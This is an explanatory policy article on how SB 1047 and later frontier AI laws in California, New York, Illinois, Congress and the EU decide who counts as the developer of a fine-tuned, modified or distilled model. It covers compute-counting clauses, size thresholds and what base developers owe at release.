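# How frontier AI bills after SB 1047 treated modification by third parties

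## SB 1047's rule on modified models and the laws that came after it

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill. It would have required companies that train the largest AI models to take reasonable care that those models did not cause mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, both houses passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. One of its most disputed features was that the original developer in most cases kept a duty of care over versions of its model that others had altered. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on the same class of models, and members of Congress have proposed more. These measures mostly require developers to publish their safety practices, assess the risks of their models and report serious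 incidents.

### Weights, fine-tuning and open release

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad range of data so that people can use it for many purposes. The large AI companies' chatbots and coding agents run on such models. A model's response to a given input depends on its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that training gradually adjusts until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. To single out the biggest training efforts, most legislators have chosen to count the arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used over the whole of training. The usual threshold for a "frontier" model is 10^26 FLOPs.

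When training ends, the weights are a set of computer files, and anyone who has the files can change the model as well as run it. The most common way to change it is fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights by training the finished model on additional data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on discharge summaries so that it writes them in the hospital's style. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. If a developer has trained a model to refuse to explain how to culture a pathogen, a modest amount of further training can undo this, because the refusal training only set the values of weights. A programmer can also leave the weights unchanged and connect the model to a search engine, or build it into software that lets it act for hours without supervision. The combined system may be able to do things that the model alone could not.

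Who can make these changes depends on how the developer releases the model. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Some also offer fine-tuning, but the altered copy stays on those servers, where the company can monitor it and shut it off. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. A student in another country can fine-tune a copy on rented hardware and post the result, and someone else can download that version and alter it again. Neither has to tell the developer, who has no list of the copies and cannot recall them.

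Here, "base developer" means the company that trained the original model, and "third-party modifier" means any other person or company that changes a model and uses or shares the result.

### What counted as a derivative

SB 1047 applied to "covered models". In the text that lawmakers sent to the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Fine-tuning could produce a new covered model, with the fine-tuner as its developer, but only if the fine-tuning itself took at least 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Below that line the modifier was not a "developer" and owed nothing. The altered model was instead a "covered model derivative", and the bill recognized four kinds:

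- An unmodified copy of a covered model, such as a download that someone runs exactly as released.
- A copy altered after training by some means other than fine-tuning, for instance by giving it tools or new data to consult.
- A copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 FLOP.
- A copy combined with other software.

Every kind of derivative in SB 1047's definition starts from a copy of the original model. Distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, doesn't copy any weights, so a distilled model would normally have fallen outside the definition, however much it had learned from the original.

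The clause on fine-tuned copies also appears to contain a drafting error. It described a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 FLOP, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, this excluded a copy that someone fine-tuned for $500, although cheap fine-tuning is the easiest way to remove a model's safeguards. If 10^26 FLOP cost exactly $100 million, then $10 million buys 10^25 FLOP, and the literal wording covers only fine-tuning runs between 10^25 and 3×10^25 FLOP, a range in which hardly anyone works. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy in a database of AI legislation, has the same wording, so a typesetting error does not explain it.

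Readers at the time interpreted the clause differently. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the late-August bill, treats any copy or modified version of a covered model as a derivative. Lawyers at Covington, on the firm's blog Inside Global Tech, described derivatives as copies fine-tuned with *at least* 3×10^25 FLOP, which was actually the test for a new covered model. A court would probably have followed the clause's evident purpose and counted every fine-tune below that threshold as a derivative. A second gap would have been harder to resolve by appealing to purpose. A fine-tuning run above 3×10^25 FLOP that cost less than $10 million met neither fine-tuning definition. Such runs would have become possible once computing prices fell to about a third of the level just assumed, unless the state raised the FLOP threshold first.

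### What the base developer owed

The bill's duties were meant to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it; and other harms of comparable gravity. Nearly every duty mentioned derivatives, but some covered only the copies that the developer controlled.

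| Duty of a covered model's developer | Derivatives within its reach |
|---|---|
| Before training: protect against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | Only those the developer controlled |
| Before training: be able to carry out a full shutdown | Only those the developer controlled |
| Before training: adopt a written safety and security protocol, with a procedure for testing the risks of derivatives | All |
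| Before use or release: assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm | The clause covered the original model; the protocol's tests covered derivatives |
| Before use or release: take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place | All |
| Before use or release: take reasonable care that people could trace actions and resulting harms to the right model | All, as far as reasonably possible |
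| No use or release where an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | All |
| Report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | Only those the developer controlled |

The shutdown duty covers only copies of a model that the developer controls, because a developer cannot shut down a file on a stranger's computer. According to the section-by-section summary, once a developer has released the weights, copies held by other people are outside its control and outside the duty.

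The duties of care had no such limit, and for an open-weight model they applied almost entirely to the decision to publish. Afterwards the developer could still review its procedures each year, as the bill required, but it could not add a safeguard to copies already downloaded. It therefore had to test for the risks of later modification in advance. The protocol had to describe in detail how the tests assessed those risks, including the possibility that someone would use the model to make a dangerous version or to create another covered model. In practice, a careful developer would have had to fine-tune its own model before release to see whether its refusals survived and what it could do without them. If the tests had shown that a week of cheap fine-tuning would enable the model to give competent help with building a biological weapon, and that no available safeguard could prevent this,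 the ban on release at unreasonable risk would have applied. The developer could still have offered the model from its own servers if that made the risk reasonable.

Under the bill, the base developer could be held responsible for harm involving a derivative only if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled the harm. The bill also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

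The Attorney General of California would have enforced these duties through civil suits. The bill gave private parties no right to sue over them, though employees could seek an injunction under its whistleblower provisions and victims kept any claims they had under other law. A developer could face civil penalties only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations it was 30 percent. The Attorney General could also seek damages and injunctions.

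One provision that bore directly on modification would have voided contract terms that shifted liability under the bill to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. A company could have used its license to prohibit downstream users from building weapons, but not to transfer its own liability under the bill to them.

### How the rule changed between February and August 2024

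Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The early version based a developer's duties on what its model could be made to do, and set no threshold at which a modified model became someone else's responsibility. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the 20 March version, explains that a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included those that would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model. A developer that could not rule them out had to take safeguards against anyone using the model, or a derivative of it, to cause critical harm, and had to impose reasonable requirements on the developers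 of derivatives. That last duty, which would have made the base developer a kind of supervisor of those who modified its model, is not in the final text.

By April the determination had become a "limited duty exemption". That month's amended text, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), allowed it only for covered models that were not derivatives. Developers still had to rule out hazardous capabilities to qualify.

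The obvious weakness was that the bill set no upper limit on how much a model could be modified and still count as a derivative. If a second company took an open-weight model and trained it for months on its own data, the result might owe more to the second company than to the first, yet the first would still have had to worry about it as a derivative. An amendment in early June, after the Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, set a relative limit, under which a model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the original training compute no longer counted as a derivative. Within two weeks, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed an absolute limit of 3×10^25 FLOP in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), prepared for a hearing on 18 June.

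For a model at the 10^26 FLOP threshold, the two rules require nearly the same amount of compute, since a quarter of 10^26 is 2.5×10^25, but they diverge as models grow. If the original was trained on 10^27 FLOP, a modifier would have had to use 2.5×10^26 FLOP to take over responsibility under the June rule, but only 3×10^25, or 3 percent of the original compute, under the fixed rule. The committee's amendments also abolished the limited duty exemption, so every developer of a covered model now had duties toward derivatives, even if the model was plainly harmless. At this stage the definition listed three kinds of derivative. The fourth, a copy combined with other software, came later in the summer.

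The August amendments added a spending threshold to the test. A person who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would never be a developer under the bill, and no agency could alter that figure. Nathan Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the three advocacy groups that sponsored the bill. His *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* described the change as protection for the open-source ecosystem. Only a person's own spending counted, because someone who downloads a model often cannot know how much fine-tuning others have already done. Calvin expected ordinary common-law standards to stop groups from splitting a large run into small ones to stay under the threshold.

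The same package replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. It limited the bill to harms the developer had caused or materially enabled, and it restricted civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent risk. It also dropped the planned Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator, and moved its main tasks to an existing agency.

The $10 million threshold increased the number of altered models for which the base developer alone had to take care, a side effect that the sponsors' account leaves out. The bill could make only the modifier or the base developer responsible for an altered model, so each time the drafters relieved more modifiers, they left more versions to the base developer. The softer standard of care and the causation limit partly offset this. But the amendment that reassured people who fine-tune open models did nothing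 for the companies that decide whether to release those models.

### The open-source objection and the veto

Critics argued that a company cannot see, supervise or undo what strangers do with weights it has published, so a duty of care over derivatives would make it responsible for other people's choices. They said cautious companies would stop publishing weights, and researchers and start-ups that build on open models would lose the models they depend on. Some also feared that the shutdown duty would force developers to build a remote "kill switch" into every download. The sponsors replied that the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, that small fine-tuners had no duties, and that a developer would be liable only if its model had materially enabled the wrongdoer. Calvin wrote that the original developer had not enabled the harm if a malicious actor could just as easily have built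 the dangerous model from scratch. On shutdown, the Assembly committee told the open-source community that it could "rest easy". These replies resolved the concerns about the kill switch and small fine-tuners, but not the main objection, because the bill could have stopped an open-weight release if testing showed that cheap modification would make the model catastrophically dangerous. Supporters thought it should, so the disagreement was about whether a state should ever forbid such a release, and no amendment to the thresholds could have settled it.

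The Assembly approved the final bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved it on 29 August by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia entry on the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his veto message, he objected to regulating models based on their cost and computing power, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous and the public could gain a false sense of security. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and called for regulation based on empirical evidence about AI systems and their capabilities.

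Newsom's stated reasons for the veto did not include derivatives, fine-tuning or open-weight release, although the last two had caused much argument. His point about small models is partly relevant, because a cheap, specialized and dangerous model may well be a fine-tuned copy of an expensive one. The sponsors understood SB 1047 to cover that case through the base developer, but the bill did not cover a dangerous small model that someone had trained independently. Newsom therefore took no position for or against the bill's approach to modified models.

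### The measures that followed

SB 1047 was partly a disclosure bill. It would have required developers to publish their safety protocols and auditors' reports, with redactions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Guide to SB 1047* that transparency was the main thing the bill would add to existing law. The state laws that followed built on these disclosure requirements.

California acted first, one year to the day after the veto, when Governor Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. His office announced it in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it, and a separate "chapter amendment" containing those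 changes became law in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the amendment moved the act closer to California's, including in some key definitions. Some differences remain; for example, New York requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Commentary on RAISE from 2025 may describe the version before these changes.

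Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes it as largely modeled on the California and New York laws. Its main addition revives a requirement from SB 1047 that large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. No other state requires this (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard, because frontier developers operate nationwide. All three laws place their main duties on whoever trained the frontier model.

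Congress has passed nothing comparable. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would displace state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced a stand-alone bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, with provisions on audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill has six sponsors, three from each party, and was referred to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eleven other AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

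The most recent proposal is an outline by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, which Jacobs' office published on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It is not yet a bill. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any federal bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

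| Measure | Main dates | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed | Passed June 2025; signed 19 December 2025 | Replaced by the amended version before taking effect |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Amendment introduced 6 January 2026; signed 27 March 2026 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
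| Illinois SB 315 | Sent to the governor 26 June 2026; signed 6 July 2026 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Great American AI Act (Congress) | Draft released 4 June 2026 | Not enacted; source of the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Congress) | Introduced and referred to committee 23 July 2026 | Not enacted; lapses on 3 January 2027 unless passed |
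| Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer proposal (Congress) | Outline released 19 November 2026 | Outline only |

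## Who counts as the developer once a model has been changed

SB 1047 would have held either the base developer or a large-scale modifier responsible for almost every altered copy of a covered model. The laws enacted since have no separate category for derivative models. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act as amended, Illinois's SB 315 and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act all impose duties on a "frontier developer", roughly a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model.

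A base developer has that status because of its original model. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, SB 53 does not hold developers liable for what others make from their models. A modifier has duties of its own only if changing someone else's model amounts to training a frontier model. SB 53 does not define "train", but fine-tuning is a kind of training, so whether a modifier has these duties depends on how the law counts the computing power used to produce the altered model.

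### The compute-counting clause

SB 53's definitions, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, describe a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They then list what goes into the total. The original run counts, and so do later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at a task.)

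One uncontroversial effect of the clause is to count a developer's own later training stages toward the threshold. These stages can use a lot of compute. Suppose a company uses 8×10^25 FLOP on an initial run and another 4×10^25 on reinforcement learning. Neither stage passes the threshold alone, but they total 1.2×10^26, so the finished model is a frontier model under the clause. Without the clause, the company could argue that training ended with the initial run.

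The clause is harder to apply when the preceding model came from somebody else. Under a cumulative reading, a modifier's total includes the base model's compute as well as its own, so anyone who fine-tunes a model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP, however briefly, has trained a frontier model. Under an own-compute reading, only the modifier's own compute counts, so it becomes a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10^26 FLOP.

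The wording gives some support to the cumulative reading. The clause includes the original training run without specifying who must have carried it out, and it refers to "a" preceding model rather than "its" preceding model. The cumulative reading also fits the reason for regulating by compute, since an altered model's abilities depend on all the training behind it, whoever paid for it.

SB 53's wording favors counting only the computing power that a developer itself used, mainly because of how the bill defines "frontier developer". The developer must have trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. A company that downloads a model and fine-tunes it for a day has not used the computing power of the original run. The definition does refer back to the counting clause, which includes the original run, but this reference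 only fixes how much computing power is needed, and the person must still have used it.

Under that reading, if one company trains a model with 8×10^25 FLOP and an unrelated company later adds 4×10^25, neither has used enough compute to be a frontier developer, even though the total exceeds 10^26. Nobody would have to publish anything about the finished model, although it would be as large as many that the law covers.

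The other texts are less clear than California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), as passed by the Senate, defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". It omits California's words about what the person has used. The definition still suggests that the trainer must be the one using the computing power, but someone who modifies a model would have a weaker case for not being a developer in Illinois than in California. But the Illinois definition of "person" includes a group of persons acting in concert, so two companies could not stay below the threshold by agreeing to split a training run.

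IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide to New York's amended act, gives the counting clause in the same words as California's. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles the Illinois text, with one change that seems to be a mistake. The states count "material modifications", but the federal bill counts any "substantial modification", which it defines elsewhere as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed. Its examples are releasing the weights, adding a feature and letting customers fine-tune the model. These changes can be important, but releasing weights takes no training compute, so the definition makes little sense in a clause that adds up training compute. The bill would require the Commerce Department to write criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days, which would give officials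 a chance to resolve the problem.

### How officials and lawyers have read the clause

SB 53 can also be read the opposite way. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, wrote that the statute seems to require a cumulative count of compute, and that this would cause problems for the many companies that build on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba had not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen, so a company that fine-tunes Qwen may be unable to tell whether it has crossed the threshold, and a regulator could not tell either. Curl added that Airbnb, a rental company that uses Qwen extensively, might become a frontier developer if it fine-tuned a large enough version for customer service.

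Curl also saw a danger in counting only a modifier's own compute. Companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, could fine-tune open-weight models and offer products with nearly frontier-level abilities while remaining outside the law. Curl proposed a compromise that counts all the compute but limits "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would include Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. Curl acknowledged that someone would then have to decide what counts as a substantial AI business.

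Curl does not address the words "the person has used", which are the best textual reason to reject the cumulative count. Curl also wrote that the California Department of Technology can update the definition, but under SB 53 the department can only recommend changes to the Legislature. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of that power among the concessions to the bill's opponents. Unless a court rules on the question first, the Legislature would have to pass another act to settle it.

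The California Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Its call for public comments, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, closed in June 2026 and takes no position on people who fine-tune other companies' models, but it quotes instructions from the statute that are relevant to the dispute. One is that the definition of "frontier developer" should cover developers "who are themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which a telephone company with a fine-tuned chatbot is not. The department must also consider whether people can find out before they begin training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. A company knows how much computing power it plans to buy, but it may never learn how much went into a model that it downloaded. For the same reason, the sponsors of SB 1047 had counted only a person's own spending.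 Outsiders would have difficulty checking under either reading, because neither the base developer nor the modifier has to publish its compute total.

In its analysis, the Assembly committee called SB 53 "much narrower" than SB 1047 and described it as aimed at developers who use an extraordinary amount of computing power. The committee's summary of the definitions repeats the phrase about what the person has used but omits the counting clause. The omission is weak evidence that the committee did not expect the clause to bring in a new class of companies, because it may have just been shortening the definition.

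Law firms have mostly warned clients without choosing a reading. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune, retrain or otherwise materially modify frontier models to assess whether the RAISE Act covers them as a result. It adds that later training could push a model over the threshold even if the first run did not. Davis Polk (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explain that the total includes later changes to a preceding model. All three guides leave out the words "the developer applies", so a client reading them would not learn that the provision can be read in more than one way.

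New York may have to address this question first. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state opened registration for large frontier developers in November, with a deadline of 1 January. According to Morrison Foerster, a company that fails to file when required faces a penalty of $1,000 a day plus the fees it owes. The penalty is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but large modifiers still have to decide whether to file, and a list of registrants will show which of them thought the law applied to them. The office that runs the register also has broad power to make rules under the act, so New York, unlike California, might be able to clarify by regulation who counts as the developer of a modified model.

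### Four companies under six measures

An example shows how much depends on the reading. Company A trains a general-purpose model with 2×10^26 FLOP and publishes the weights. Three other companies then use it:

- B, a telephone company, fine-tunes the model with 10^22 FLOP into a general assistant for its subscribers. At the prices that C pays, the computing costs about $3,000.
- C, a start-up, fine-tunes the model with 4×10^25 FLOP, at a cost of $12 million, to make a more capable general-purpose model.
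- D, another start-up, spends $6 million on distilling A's model into a smaller one, which it trains from scratch on A's outputs. At the same prices, this buys 2×10^25 FLOP.

The measures also test for cost and size, so the example needs some further facts. A paid $150 million for its training run, when computing power was more expensive. At the prices C paid, the run would have cost $60 million, and neither SB 1047 nor the original RAISE Act would have covered the model. A had revenue of $2 billion last year and $4 billion over three years, during which it spent $6 billion on AI development. B has annual revenue of $3 billion but has spent only $40 million on AI. C's revenue is $80 million and D's is $20 million, and neither has spent more than $100 million on AI.

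| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developer; its duties extend to B's version | No duties | Developer of a new covered model | No duties |
| RAISE Act, as passed | Large developer | No duties | No duties | Makes a frontier model but is too small to have duties |
| SB 53, SB 315 and RAISE as amended, own-compute reading | Large frontier developer | No duties | No duties | No duties |
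| The same three laws, cumulative reading | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer, not large | No duties |
| FRONTIER Act, own-compute reading | Large frontier developer | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| FRONTIER Act, cumulative reading | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer, below the size tiers | Frontier developer, below the size tiers | No duties |

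C's position changes the most from SB 1047 to the later laws. SB 1047 would have treated C as a developer, and shifted responsibility for the modified model from A to C, because C's fine-tuning exceeded both 3×10^25 FLOP and $10 million. On the own-compute reading of the state laws, C would have no obligations unless it used more than 10^26 FLOP of its own, over three times SB 1047's threshold. A has no duty of care over C's version under the later laws either, so it is possible that no company is responsible for a heavily modified model.

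Under the cumulative reading, C would again count as a frontier developer, but the results are odd. C used 4,000 times as much computing power as B, and its changes are far more likely to have created new risks. Yet B would have the full duties of a large frontier developer, including publishing a safety framework, because it has a big telephone business. C would have only the lighter duties that apply to every frontier developer. Davis Polk explains that New York's act directs civil enforcement at large developers, so C could neglect its reporting duties there without facing civil penalties.

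Even under the cumulative reading, which counts the compute of the base model, some modified models could fall outside SB 53 because a frontier model has to be a foundation model. The bill defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. If B had fine-tuned the model only to answer questions about phone bills, it could argue that the result was no longer designed for generality. Airbnb could probably argue the same. The definition therefore excludes many harmless uses, but it would not exclude a general model that someone had changed only by removing its refusals, because that version would be as general as the original.

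The original RAISE Act posed less risk to B and C. Its text, also on Counsel Stack, had no clause adding later fine-tuning to the original run. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) shows this difference in its comparison table. The act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and it counted only the cost of the final training run. Its duties fell only on a "large developer", which had to have spent over $100 million in total on computing power for training frontier models. Neither a $3,000 run nor a $12 million run came close to these dollar thresholds. If a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model and kept none, the recipient became the large developer and took over its duties. An ordinary open-weight release would not have met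 that test, since the developer gives others a license and keeps its own rights.

### Distillation and the deleted $5 million rule

D owes nothing under any of these measures, although its model may have learned much of what A's model can do. SB 1047's definition of a derivative required a copy of the original model, and the state laws count changes to a preceding model, but D trained a new model without copying A's. If D had instead fine-tuned someone's small open-weight model on A's outputs, that small model would have been the preceding one, and A's 2×10^26 FLOP would still not have counted.

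New York's legislature had tried to cover distillation in the original RAISE Act, under which a model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if its compute cost exceeded $5 million. The act defined distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. D's $6 million model would have met the cost test, but D would have had no duties because it had not spent $100 million training frontier models.

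The $5 million rule could therefore have affected only companies that were already large developers, not a start-up like D. If A had distilled its own model for $6 million and released the small version, A would have had to meet the act's duties for that version too. The same would have been true of a large company that distilled a competitor's model.

Governor Hochul's amendments, signed in March 2026, deleted the distillation rule along with the $100 million cost test. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the governor had reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's or veto the bill, and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that kept some of New York's other provisions.

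Curl argues that a compute threshold may need to include the compute of the larger "teacher" model. By that method, D's model would count as 2.2×10^26 FLOP and be a frontier model in California. Otherwise, Curl warns, a developer could avoid SB 53 by training a large teacher model and distilling it into a small one below the threshold. This warning is slightly overstated, because whoever trained the teacher is already a frontier developer and, if it is a large one, must assess the risks of using the teacher internally. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only for frontier models, so the company could release the small model without one. The original RAISE Act would have prevented this for distillation runs costing more than $5 million.

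Counting the teacher's compute would also bring back a harder version of the tracing problem. A person who fine-tunes a model knows which model it is. Training data gathered from the internet may contain text from many models, and a company may not know how much each one generated. A workable rule would probably have to apply only to deliberate distillation of a known model, as New York's definition did in practice.

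### Who is large enough to have the main duties

Even a modifier that counts as a frontier developer may have few duties, since the most demanding ones apply only to large frontier developers. In all three states, these are developers whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. California lawmakers added a revenue test in the summer of 2025 to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They first set the threshold at $100 million, then raised it to $500 million in September.

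Revenue is easy to verify, but it is a poor guide to whether a company is working at the frontier of AI. A revenue threshold includes supermarkets and airlines, and it can leave out a well-funded laboratory that has spent billions on training but has not yet sold anything. The second problem has already led to a proposal in New York. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a bill introduced at the end of October would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion over three years on developing frontier models. The bill would also exclude a company like B, whose spending on AI is tiny compared with its revenue, and C would still be far too small to be covered.

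Under the FRONTIER Act, a large frontier developer is one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, and only developers in this tier would undergo assessments by federally licensed outside organizations. Fine-tuning and other modification count toward the spending totals, so a company could in principle become large mainly by modifying other people's models. But it would first have to be a frontier developer, and on the own-compute reading it could spend billions on many separate fine-tuning projects without becoming one.

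Federal officials could raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds but could not lower them. They would have to consider advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability with less compute, which would normally be a reason to lower a compute threshold. As modification and distillation improve, more of the models with dangerous abilities may come from companies below the thresholds, and officials would have no power to extend the bill to those companies.

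### Other ways to decide who the developer is

A law can also base developer status on what a modification does, rather than on compute or revenue. MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* contrasts the frontier laws with Colorado's SB 205, a 2024 act on discrimination by AI systems, which extended developers' obligations to anyone who intentionally and substantially modified a system. Under this kind of test, a $3,000 alteration could matter if it created a new risk. That suits the removal of safeguards, which is cheap. But it leaves modifiers uncertain, because they have to judge their own changes before they know whether they have any duties.

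The policy analyst Dean Ball's model federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball 2025), would make anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise substantially modifies a model's weights "a developer of that fine-tuned model". It has no compute threshold, so nobody would need to know how much compute A had used. B and C would each be the developer of its own version, and D would be the developer of its new model because it directed the training.

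Few duties would follow from that status. Ball's draft requires a published safety framework only from developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in 36 months. Developers of language models made mainly for children must publish a separate document on how their models should behave, as must developers that have at least 25 million monthly users and products that minors may foreseeably use. If B's assistant had that many users, B would have to publish the second document. C and D would probably have no duties under these provisions. The draft leaves harm to ordinary lawsuits. Courts should consider how the developer distributed the model and who had "material control", meaning both the practical ability and the legal authority to direct or modify the system in the situation that caused the harm. A company that had published its weights would often lack such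 control over a stranger's copy, though the draft creates no presumption either way.

Ball's definition identifies who made each version, and the size tests then determine who has to publish anything. In the state laws, a single compute total helps answer both questions, so a reading broad enough to include C also includes B. Ball's approach is clearer, but by itself it would not produce any more information about C's model than the own-compute reading of SB 53.

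The European Union uses a ratio. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for the AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider (the EU's term for the responsible company) of the modified model if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. For A's model, that threshold is about 6.7×10^25 FLOP. C used 4×10^25, or 20 percent of the original, so C would not become a provider. C would also have been below the 25 percent threshold that SB 1047 briefly contained in June 2024. A ratio reflects how much of the finished model is the modifier's own work, but it allows larger modifications as base models grow.

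The guidelines also deal with undisclosed compute, the problem Curl raised about Qwen. If a modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's compute, it uses one third of a fixed legal threshold. For models in the EU's systemic-risk category, that threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so the line falls to about 3.3×10^24. C would then count as a provider, but only because A had kept its figure secret. D would be a provider in any case if it offered its model in Europe, because it trained a new general-purpose model. D used 2×10^25 FLOP, which is enough for the EU to presume that the model poses systemic risk but only a fifth of the American thresholds.

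## What the base developer must do at release and afterwards

SB 1047 would have required the base developer to take care over versions of its model that other people made. The later measures mostly tie the base developer's duties to its own release of the model.

Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a frontier model by making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025. Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025), a record of the bill's progress, shows that lawmakers last amended it six days before the hearing, so the analysis describes the text that became law. The FRONTIER Act, as the U.S. House of Representatives published it, lists the same four purposes but excludes giving a model to a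 third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. A company can therefore send its model to an outside laboratory for testing without deploying it.

The four purposes SB 53 uses to describe a release closely match the four kinds of derivative SB 1047 used to describe a release's results. A company that publishes weights deploys the model for all four purposes at once. When a third party later fine-tunes a copy and posts it, the base developer has not deployed anything new.

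### The transparency report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Under SB 53, it can put the required information in the system card or model card that AI companies commonly publish with a new model.

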